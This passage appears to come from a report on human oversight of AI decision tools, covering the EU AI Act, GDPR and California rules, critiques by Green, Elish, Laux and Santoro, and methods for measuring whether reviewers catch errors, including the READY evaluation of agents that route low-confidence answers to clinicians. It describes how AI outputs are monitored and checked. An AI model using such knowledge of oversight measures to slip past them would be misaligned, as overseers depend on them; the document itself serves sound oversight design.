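The wrong remedy can make the problem worse. A reviewer with 500 cases in a seven-hour day has about 50 seconds for each. If she had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, she could read the case in the meantime, but she would have only about 20 seconds left to study the advice and decide.

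An office can investigate why its reviewers passed harmful letters by mixing those letters with sound ones and giving them to other reviewers under different conditions. Some would see the letters without the tool's label, some would have more time, and some would receive extra documents. If hiding the label is enough for reviewers to catch the errors, having them judge each letter before seeing the label may help. If they catch the errors only with extra documents, the office should add those documents to the file before it asks reviewers to think harder.

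## Responsibility, legal duties and the case against relying on human review

Many remedies for weak review take time or staff, so an organisation can save money by appointing reviewers without giving them what they need. Lawmakers have tried to prevent this by specifying what human review must involve. Critics reply that people often cannot do what these laws require, and that mandating review can make a harmful tool look safe.

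### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include recruitment tools such as the one that scores recorded interviews. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build controls into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) calls the similar list in the draft Act vague, and reports that the European Parliament wanted to add that people should not interfere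 where this would increase risk or worsen performance. The final Act omits this addition, so reviewers must generally be able to override a tool even if their overrides make its results worse on average.

The central duty of deployers under Article 26, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could include enough time, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It therefore sets no fixed limit on how many recordings an employer may require one hiring manager to watch in a day.

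These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed their planned start in August 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* still includes the duty to assign competent overseers.

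An employer cannot avoid high-risk status for an AI system by having a person make the final decision. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a manager who signs off on a hire after a tool has ranked the applicants. Arthur Cox explains that a person's involvement does not change what the system is used for. The guidelines are not strictly binding, but Skadden expects them to influence regulators (*AI Act Update*, 2026).

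The guidelines settle which systems need oversight, but there is still little official detail on how to provide it. The Commission planned separate guidelines for 2026 on the duties of providers and deployers, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Technical standards will also matter, because a company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it complies with the Act. Laux said in *The Human Interface*, an Oxford Internet Institute podcast from early 2026, that the international standards body ISO was nowhere near finishing its standard on human oversight.

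He also described a choice facing the people who write these standards. They could ask only whether an organisation has instructed its overseers, in which case an employer could comply by giving a hiring manager two pages about bias. Or they could require the employer to test whether reading those pages changed how the manager works, which would be slower and more expensive.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

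Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one exception, but someone who has consented can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

The article covers only decisions that software makes alone, so adding a reviewer can take a decision outside it. Laux cites critics who feared that even a rubber stamp would be enough. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2017 with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, which is usually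 the deployer.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to some organisations that only supply a score. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could escape the rules because it did not decide on the loan, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

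A clerk at the lender who formally approves each refusal therefore does not necessarily protect the agency. But it is hard to tell when a lender draws strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If the scores were accurate, lenders who considered each application carefully might also refuse nearly everyone with a poor score. Judges would need to know what else the lenders had looked at, and whether it could have changed their minds.

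### California's rules

California finalised rules on automated decision-making in 2025. From January 2027, businesses that use it for significant decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education or healthcare must notify people beforehand, explain decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

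The definition of human involvement is unusually concrete. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

| | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must do or be able to do | Freedom to disagree | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's limits, the meaning of its output and the risk of automation bias | Be able to monitor the system, reverse its output and stop it | Authority and "necessary support" | Provider for the design, deployer for the people |
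| GDPR | Enough to judge the case, including all relevant data | Be able to change the decision | Authority to change it | Controller, sometimes including the supplier of a score |
| California | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | Authority to make or change the decision | The business that uses the technology |

A hiring manager who has the power to ignore scores but never opens a recording would fail California's test, because she does not analyse anything besides the score. Her approval would probably also count as a token gesture under the GDPR. The AI Act is less clear about her case, since most of its requirements concern what overseers are able to do. None of the three laws sets a minimum review time per case.

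### Green's argument

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the best-known case against relying on such rules. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. This covers a judge who sees a defendant's risk score, but not an auditor who examines a year of scores.

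His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies ask of them.
2. Requiring it anyway makes flawed tools seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.
3. Agencies should therefore have to justify both the tool and the proposed oversight before they use either.

Green bases his first premise on research into how people use algorithmic advice. Much of the evidence on over-reliance supports him, but people do not always fail. For example, hotline workers often resisted wrong scores from the Allegheny County child-protection tool, which some of Green's 41 documents cover. If the premise means that people cannot oversee algorithms, it is too strong. His conclusion needs only the weaker claim that nobody can assume people will succeed, and the mixed evidence supports that.

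The second premise combines a claim about reassurance with one about blame. Laux cites an experiment by Aoki in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was involved. This supports the claim about reassurance, but it does not show that oversight leads governments to adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. Without a review requirement, some agencies might have dropped a flawed tool, but others might have used it without human review, which could be worse.

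The second premise also holds better under some laws than others. Green calls oversight policies a "regulatory loophole". That description fits the GDPR and California's rules, under which sufficient human involvement can free an organisation from duties it would otherwise have. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system remains high-risk even with a human reviewer, and the provider must still meet other requirements, such as those on data quality and technical documentation, though the reviewer might still give the public false assurance.

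Green cites a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed poor detective work. The detectives may well have been careless, but that leaves open whether the department should have given them the software.

### Justification before use

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency write a report explaining why it is suitable for the decision, with evidence that it improves on human decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public can then review the report, and the agency may use the algorithm only after democratic approval. Green does not want governments to ban all algorithms or to let them run without people. But adding a reviewer does not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy.

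The AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) contains a weaker version of this. Before using a high-risk system, public authorities must assess its effects on fundamental rights, as must companies that use one to evaluate creditworthiness or set certain insurance prices. They must describe their human oversight, but they need neither experimental evidence that it works nor public approval.

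Laux likes much of Green's proposal but doubts that every agency could produce the evidence it requires. An agency can count deaths and injuries, but to show that reviewers protect fundamental rights, it first needs agreement on what a fair result is. A report full of figures may make fairness seem more certain than it is. For example, a housing office could test whether its reviewers catch an incorrect notice period, but it would struggle to test whether they treat tenants fairly.

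Another objection is that the people who write and approve the justification are fallible too. An agency that wants the tool has an incentive to write a favourable report, just as a product team has an incentive to describe its system as harmless. Approval also happens only once, but the tool and the cases keep changing.

Waiting for evidence can also do harm. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, children came to less harm when child-protection teams could see a risk score. If the county had refused to use any score until it had proof, it could not have run the trial. Green's rule is more workable if it permits limited, closely monitored trials before wider use, and the public could approve those trials too.

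### Failure through bad conditions

Some researchers think reviewers fail because they lack time, information or authority, all of which their organisations can provide. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out describe what would have to change. Green himself has since said that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases, according to Hindi's *Green* (2025), a University of Michigan news item.

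The reply is effective against any claim that human review must fail, because the Polish clerks who feared their supervisors would probably have refused more profiles under better managers. But better conditions do not always solve the problem. Wrong advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had time, resources and training.

Good conditions for review also cost money. An office whose reviewers have a sixth of the time they need must employ six times as many, which may cost more than the tool saves. An agency that bought the tool to reduce staff is unlikely to hire them voluntarily, so lawmakers could cap the number of cases per reviewer. An inspector can check a cap more easily than "competence", although a single cap would suit neither minor cases, such as dripping taps, nor serious ones, such as evictions.

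Someone who accepts this reply can still agree with Green's conclusion, because if better conditions make review work, the agency can demonstrate that in a trial. The reply does change how often one should expect review to succeed.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system can be blamed for something they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

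One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it, because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier.

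Nothing in the control room showed those valves were closed. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission described wider problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Yet the control room's designers had left out readings the operators needed, and the managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the plant running.

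Elish objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator's mistakes and seldom to the designer's or manager's. She does not claim that the operators made no mistakes, and she accepts that operators do not always take the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong.

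Elish studied public perceptions, mostly in America, through a few well-known accidents. Her cases show how a person can become a moral crumple zone, but not how often this happens to office reviewers. A reviewer who approves a bad letter may attract no attention unless a tenant complains or a newspaper takes an interest.

### A reviewer with authority but no time

Suppose a housing reviewer can hold any letter, has the tenants' files and knows how to check the letters against them. She receives 500 letters a day but has time to check only 84 properly. She approves one that gives a tenant the wrong date for an eviction hearing, and the tenant loses his home.

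In one sense she could have prevented this, because she had time to check that letter. But if she chose her 84 letters at random, any harmful letter had an 83 per cent chance of passing unchecked. It would be unfair to blame her for the letters that nobody could have expected her to check, and whoever set the workload is responsible for those.

She may still be responsible for how she used her time. If 60 of the letters were about evictions and easy to recognise, she could have checked all of them and still had time for 24 others. Checking letters in order of arrival would then have been a poor choice, unless her manager had told her to. If nothing distinguished the harmful letter from the rest, she is not at fault for failing to prioritise it.

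She would also be at fault if she recorded that she had checked letters she had not opened, or if she never told her manager that the workload was impossible. Both faults are less serious if the software offers only an "approved" button, or if colleagues have lost their jobs for complaining. Once the manager knows about the workload and leaves it unchanged, he can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

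Blaming one of these people does not automatically reduce the blame on the others. The manager's unreasonable workload is still unreasonable even if the reviewer ignored an obvious warning. If the provider hid information the reviewer needed, the provider should also answer for the harm.

Legal rules can differ from this moral account in either direction. An American aviation rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and Elish observes that this has not changed even though the autopilot now controls most of the flight. The AI Act, by contrast, makes the deployer responsible for giving overseers authority and support. Laux suggests considering whether overseers should be liable for intentional or negligent failures, as doctors already are. If courts judged negligence without considering workload, however, the housing reviewer would be held liable for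 her manager's decision.

A law can also reward an organisation for adding a human overseer. Laux notes that a draft EU directive on AI liability seemed not to apply when a human overseer came between the AI's output and the damage. The Commission later withdrew the proposal.

### Institutionalised distrust

Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated. Democracies use elections, courts and divided powers to limit the damage that politicians with the same faults can do. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that this built-in distrust is what makes it reasonable to trust a democratic government. Laux applies the idea to AI under the name institutionalised distrust.

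He separates first-degree overseers, who can affect the initial decision, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. The hiring manager is a first-degree overseer, while an auditor or someone who hears appeals is second-degree. Either kind may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. For example, an auditor who hopes for repeat business may go easy on a client.

The table applies his six principles to the hiring tool.

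| Principle | Possible use | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The employer tests whether managers notice faulty scores | People may disagree about which scores are fair |
| Periodical mandates | The employer has to change its auditor every few years | A new auditor knows the system less well |
| Collective decisions | A panel decides disputed cases | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
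| Limited powers | Several capable bodies check one another's work | Dividing power may give some of it to a less capable body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Rejected applicants can appeal | They need to know the reasons for their rejection |
| Transparency | The employer publishes how well its overseers perform | The public may not understand the results |

Laux expects the principles to do more for incentives than for competence. Rotating auditors may make them less competent, so he recommends combining rotation with a minimum standard. He also criticises the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm certain biometric identifications. A second person may make corruption harder, but he thinks pooling judgements to reach better answers takes at least three people.

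The principles come from democratic theory, and Laux did not test them on overseers. He wrote mainly about public institutions, where citizens can demand reasons and vote officials out. A private employer is freer to choose a friendly auditor and keep poor test results to itself, unless a law prevents it.

### Decisions before deployment

In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t*, the business ethicist Michael Santoro would rather prevent errors than have people catch them. He considers last-minute intervention too slow and inconsistent, especially in a crisis. He imagines software that sends too many police patrols to minority neighbourhoods. If dispatchers override individual recommendations, the faulty model remains in use, and redirecting a patrol affects other neighbourhoods in ways a dispatcher may not foresee. Santoro wants designers to examine the training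 data and decide beforehand how to balance efficiency against fairness.

He also questions the idea that people must supply the context that software lacks. Security officers looking for a suspicious white van may notice how it is driven or where it stops. He argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide people, designers can put them into the model, which will apply them more consistently than people do.

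This holds for recurring cues that someone can record. If reviewers keep finding rent receipts that the flagging tool has ignored, the office should give the tool access to the receipts. But some useful facts are rare, and others come up only when someone telephones the tenant. Three Mile Island also shows the danger of relying on foresight, since its designers believed they had planned for every risk. Santoro accepts that managers must keep monitoring results for unintended consequences, so his approach moves human judgement to other stages without removing it.

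### Where the positions differ

Green, Laux and Santoro all reject the idea that a person at the end of the process makes a system safe, and all want more work before deployment. They differ most over what an organisation should do when it has no good evidence that its reviewers catch errors. Green would not let a government agency deploy the tool. Laux would also ask for tests where a clear benchmark exists, but on questions of fairness he would rely more on appeals, rotation and publicity. Santoro would improve the model and its objectives instead of asking reviewers to do better. Those who blame reviewers' failures on bad conditions would give them more time and authority, then see whether they improve.

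They also trust different people. Green gives the public the final decision, though the public may lack the expertise to judge a technical report. Santoro relies on designers but wants democratic accountability for their choices. Laux prefers not to depend on any one group and has groups check each other, which takes more people and time.

For the housing office, the choice depends partly on the kind of error. A wrong notice period is easy to define, so the office can improve the tool, test its reviewers and refuse to launch the tool if too many errors remain. Whether a letter treats a vulnerable tenant fairly is harder to specify or test in advance, so the tenant needs to be able to appeal to someone with the time and authority to change the outcome.

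## Measuring whether a review programme does more good than harm

An agency that had to justify its reviewers before using a tool, as Green proposes, would need to know how much harm they prevent. So would any office deciding whether to keep paying them. Either could use this formula:

net value = harm prevented − (harm from wrong overrides + harm from delay + cost of review + harm from false assurance)

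### Choosing the comparison

In the 10,000-case example, the reviewer spent 387 hours on 1,160 flagged cases and stopped 144 of the 200 harmful ones. Suppose the cases are AI-drafted letters, and she also blocks 49 of the 980 sound drafts that the tool flagged. The office puts the cost of sending a harmful letter at £400, blocking a sound one at £40, the day's delay to each flagged letter at £2 and an hour of review at £30. Compared with sending every draft unread, review prevents £57,600 of harm and costs £15,890, so its net value is about £41,700.

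False assurance could cancel out this gain. If the manager trusts the reviewer enough to extend the system to eviction notices, and ten wrong notices reach tenants at a cost of £5,000 each, the net value falls to about −£8,300. This loss would not appear in the reviewer's own records, so the office has to ask which decisions its managers made because they believed the review was working.

The result also depends on what the office would do otherwise. The next table uses two assumptions: the reviewer, skimming all 10,000 drafts in the same 387 hours, would catch 40 per cent of the harmful ones and block 5 per cent of the sound ones, and staff writing the letters themselves would produce 40 harmful ones.

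| Arrangement | Harmful letters sent | Sound letters blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags drafts, reviewer decides | 56 | 49 |
| No reviewer, every draft goes out | 200 | 0 |
| No reviewer, software blocks every flagged draft | 20 | 980 |
| No flagging tool, reviewer skims every draft | 120 | 490 |
| No AI drafts, staff write every letter | 40 | 0 |

Compared with automatic blocking, the reviewer lets through 36 more harmful letters but 931 more sound ones. Tenants would also receive fewer harmful letters if the office had never deployed the drafting system, although staff would have to write 10,000 letters themselves. A manager who reports only that review stopped 144 harmful letters is using the comparison that makes review look best.

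Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend comparing current diagnostic practice with the same process plus AI, including what doctors do afterwards. They also separate simulated benefits from observed ones. One tool distinguished cancers on thyroid scans better than radiologists did, but its reported reduction in biopsies was simulated rather than measured in a trial.

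### Why activity figures fall short

The number of completed reviews shows how much work reviewers did, and the override rate shows how often they disagreed with the software, but neither shows whether the final decisions were better. An override rate can also count reworded decisions together with replaced ones. If most overrides only improve the wording, a high rate does not mean that reviewers are preventing much harm. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording how people work with AI agents, has a field for whether the reviewer reworded the agent's decision or replaced it.

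*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the tool's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a tool known to make errors is not reviewing. The second claim is too strong, because a careful reviewer may have had no errors to override. If a tool is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a batch of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. A reviewer may also examine an error closely without recognising it.

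### The minimum case record

To find out whether decisions improved, an office needs four facts about each case: the reviewer's first view if she gave one, the tool's output, the final decision and the later outcome. It should also keep records of unflagged cases, which nobody reviewed. Suppose it has records of 200 letters. A reviewer judged each letter before and after seeing the tool's label, and a later check established the right answer.

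| First view | Tool | Final decision | Letters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 140 | Everyone agreed |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 27 | The tool corrected the reviewer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 13 | The reviewer spoiled a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | The reviewer corrected the tool |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | The tool misled the reviewer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Nobody saw the error |

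The tool was right about 180 letters and wrong about 20. The reviewer corrected 8 of its 20 errors (40 per cent) but changed 13 of its 180 right answers to wrong ones (7 per cent). The final decisions were right for 175 letters, compared with 180 for the tool alone, so the pair fails the complementarity condition.

The office could count corrected and spoiled answers without recording the reviewer's first view, but the first view shows that she alone would have been right about 154 letters. It also divides the 12 uncorrected errors into 6 where the tool changed her mind and 6 where her first view was already wrong. When the first view and the tool agree, as they did for 146 letters here, the record cannot show whether she relied on the tool, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Recording a first view takes time and may change how she works, so an office might ask for one in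 only a random sample of cases.

The outcome is usually the hardest part of the record to obtain. If the office checks only the letters that tenants complain about, it will know almost nothing about the rest. Li and Wang warn of the same bias, called partial verification, in studies where only some patients have the test that would settle the diagnosis. Whoever establishes the right answer should not see the tool's label or the reviewer's decision.

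A correction can also introduce a new error, as when a reviewer fixes the date of a hearing but deletes the paragraph on legal aid. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) proposes a way to check for this in medical AI. Researchers create several versions of a case, each with a different intervention at the first serious error in the AI's sequence of decisions, and let each version continue. Annotators then judge whether the original error persists and whether a new problem has appeared, without knowing which intervention each version received.

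### Looking for misses among unflagged cases

In the 10,000-case example, the tool did not flag 8,840 drafts, 20 of which are harmful. A random 5 per cent sample of these contains 442 drafts, and on average one of them is harmful. Each of the 20 harmful drafts has a 95 per cent chance of being left out, so the chance of finding none is about 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. If the sample contains no harmful drafts, there could still be as many as 58 among the 8,840, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

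To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the office must check a number n such that:

(1 − n/8,840)²⁰ = 0.05

This gives about 1,230 drafts. At 20 minutes each, checking them takes 410 hours, more than the reviewer spends on all the flagged drafts. If the auditor recognises only 80 per cent of harmful drafts, the sample must grow to about 1,510 drafts. Finding one harmful draft also gives only a very rough estimate of the total. One in a sample of 442 suggests 20 overall, but the true number could be anywhere from 1 to more than 100.

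A small office can pool its samples over time. If it checks 442 drafts each month and the tool continues to miss 20 harmful drafts a month, the office has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them in three months. But tenants receive about 60 harmful letters in the meantime.

Risk-weighted sampling finds more misses for the same work. Suppose the 884 unflagged drafts with the highest risk scores contain 12 of the 20 harmful ones. Checking 300 of these and 142 of the remaining 7,956 should find about four harmful drafts instead of one. The office must then weight its findings, because each harmful draft found in the high-scoring group represents about 3, while each one found in the rest represents 56. Without the weights, the office would greatly overestimate the tool's miss rate. If it sampled only the high-scoring group, it would never find the harmful drafts that the tool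 rated as very safe.

Other sources of evidence can reveal harm that a sample misses, but they have biases of their own.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | How often reviewers catch errors of a known kind | The errors may be easier or odder than real ones |
| Complaints | Harm that tenants noticed | Many tenants do not know that a letter was wrong, or do not complain |
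| Incident reports | Failures that staff noticed | Staff may keep quiet if they fear blame |

Planted cases cannot show how common real errors are, and they overstate the catch rate if reviewers can recognise them. Complaints and incident reports help the office discover new kinds of error, which it can then look for in a random sample. Their number is a poor measure of safety, because it can fall when the complaint form gets longer and rise when staff begin to trust the reporting system.

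### READY

An office also needs to test the review arrangement as a whole before relying on it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a method that evaluates an AI agent together with its oversight policy and the cost of both. Most of them work at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company. They tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence. The policy was to accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the others to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

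reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × r

Here c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and r is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The researchers used half of the questions to choose the threshold that required the least review while exceeding the target reliability by 5 percentage points. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. An agent passed only if the lower end of its margin of error reached the target. The table shows five agents with a target of 76 per cent.

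| Agent | Right without review | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower end | Minimum r needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Fails at any r |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

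Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its errors less well. GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either but failed because its estimated reliability barely exceeded the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro's confidence scores took only five values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a clinician.

No clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that r was 90 per cent, and acknowledge that their results depend on this. The real figure could be lower, since cases that are hard for an agent may also be hard for clinicians. An office could test the assumption by measuring how often its reviewers get such cases right and comparing the result with the last column. GPT-5.6-Luna would fail if the result were 88 per cent.

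The same assumption implies that clinicians handling every case would reach 90 per cent, better than any arrangement that accepts some answers without review. READY therefore searches for the cheapest way to meet a chosen standard, and does not show that an agent improves on people. The 76 per cent target allows almost a quarter of answers to be wrong, and it treats a dangerous mistake the same as a trivial one unless the organisation adds a separate limit on risk.

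### Programmes with published outcomes

The Swedish mammography trial measured the cancers that screening missed as well as the work that AI support saved. Gommers and colleagues also reported how serious the missed cancers were. Among the cancers diagnosed between screenings, 75 were invasive in the AI group and 89 in the standard group, while 38 in the AI group and 48 in the standard group were larger than 2 centimetres or more advanced. These counts are descriptive, so they do not establish that AI prevented serious cancers. The trial compared AI-supported reading with double reading, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

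A court experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, allows both comparisons. A judge there decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require a cash deposit. Software recommends one or the other, based largely on the person's criminal history and age. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of them, chosen at random. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 24 per cent of the hearings where the judge saw it, and in 30 per cent of those where the judge did not.

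Seeing the software's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, although an override rate of 24 per cent might suggest that the judge was using the software critically and benefiting from it. The software alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, partly because it would have required cash from more people who would have caused no trouble.

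In many reviews, the decision determines which outcome can be observed, and the researchers had to overcome this problem. Nobody can observe what someone required to pay cash would have done if released without paying. Random assignment helps. As an invented example, suppose the judge handles 1,000 randomly chosen hearings with the software and 1,000 without.

| | Without software | With software |
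|---|---|---|
| Released, then commit a crime | 110 | 100 |
| Released, commit no crime | 610 | 600 |
| Required to pay cash | 280 | 300 |

Because the groups are random, about the same number of people in each would have committed a crime if released. Ten fewer crimes among those released therefore mean ten more correct decisions to require cash. Likewise, ten fewer harmless people released mean ten more wrong decisions to require cash, so the total number of errors has not changed. The researchers can work this out without knowing what any particular person would have done.

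The Dane County results are interim and come from one judge, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. There is little comparable evidence from corporate governance offices.

### Staged rollouts and randomised comparisons

The Dane County researchers assigned the software hearing by hearing, so the same judge worked both with and without it. If using a tool changes how someone decides the next case unaided, this design underestimates or overestimates the tool's effect. An earlier test found no such carry-over, but the test may have been too weak to detect it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time.

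One proposal is to assign the tool at random to reviewers rather than to individual cases. Some reviewers always have it, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different, randomly chosen times.

| Reviewers | Letters judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 80% |
| Have the tool for the first time this month | 88% |
| Have had the tool from the start | 83% |
| Had the tool until this month | 76% |

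The tool's immediate effect is a gain of 8 percentage points (88 − 80). Habituation, the effect of getting used to the tool, is a loss of 5 points (83 − 88), so the overall gain is 3 points. A simple trial with and without the tool would measure only this overall gain. The office would not learn that the tool had helped much more at first, or that reviewers who lost it did 4 points worse than those who never had it.

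For this pattern, Wang and Baiocchi suggest training reviewers regularly or showing them advice only when it helps. If a tool harms decisions at first but helps later, they recommend simplifying the interface or letting reviewers practise before they handle real cases. Interviews can then help explain the pattern, which may arise because reviewers accept too much advice or ignore too much.

The design needs many reviewers, because each group must contain at least one person in every period. It also assumes that the tool stays the same and that reviewers do not influence each other, which is unlikely in a small office. An office with three reviewers could instead randomise cases and accept some bias from carry-over. Randomising cases also lets it compare two review designs, for example by asking reviewers for a first view in half of the cases.

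Such trials must be large when harm is rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 56 to 40 harmful letters per 10,000, an office would need about 29,000 letters in each group, and would have to establish which of them were harmful. Detecting a rise from 80 to 90 per cent in the share of planted errors caught would take only about 200 letters with planted errors per group. The smaller trial is practical, but the office would still need to check whether the improvement extends to real errors. Where a missed error could cost someone a home, the office should compare two forms of review instead of leaving one group without review.

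### When to redesign, hire or withdraw

An office should decide in advance which findings will lead to which changes, because people who depend on a tool can usually find an excuse for a bad result.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch errors when they have enough time, but not at their normal pace | Hire staff or reduce the number of cases |
| Spoiled right answers do more harm than corrected errors prevent | Redesign the review, for example by limiting it to uncertain cases |
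| Audits find too many harmful cases among the unflagged ones | Investigate, then lower the threshold or replace the tool |
| The system with its reviewers still does worse than working without it | Withdraw the system |

Random variation makes it difficult to set a limit for audits. Suppose the office investigates whenever its monthly sample of 442 drafts contains three or more harmful ones. If the tool still misses 20 drafts a month, the sample will reach that limit by chance about once in 13 months. If the number of misses triples to 60, the office has a 58 per cent chance of noticing in any month. A limit of four would cause fewer needless investigations but reduce that chance to 35 per cent. If the office finds three harmful drafts, it should therefore check a larger sample before deciding whether to withdraw the tool.

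Changes to the system can also make old results invalid. Under READY, a new agent, different tools or a different kind of case requires a new test, while a new reliability target or cost estimate only requires a fresh calculation from the existing records. A housing office that tested its letter-drafting system on repair letters would therefore need to test it again for eviction notices. Chatrath and colleagues also do not let an agent pass when the evidence is inconclusive. An office could apply this rule according to the stakes. It could keep using the system for repair letters while it collects more data, but have staff write the eviction notices until the reviewed system has passed.
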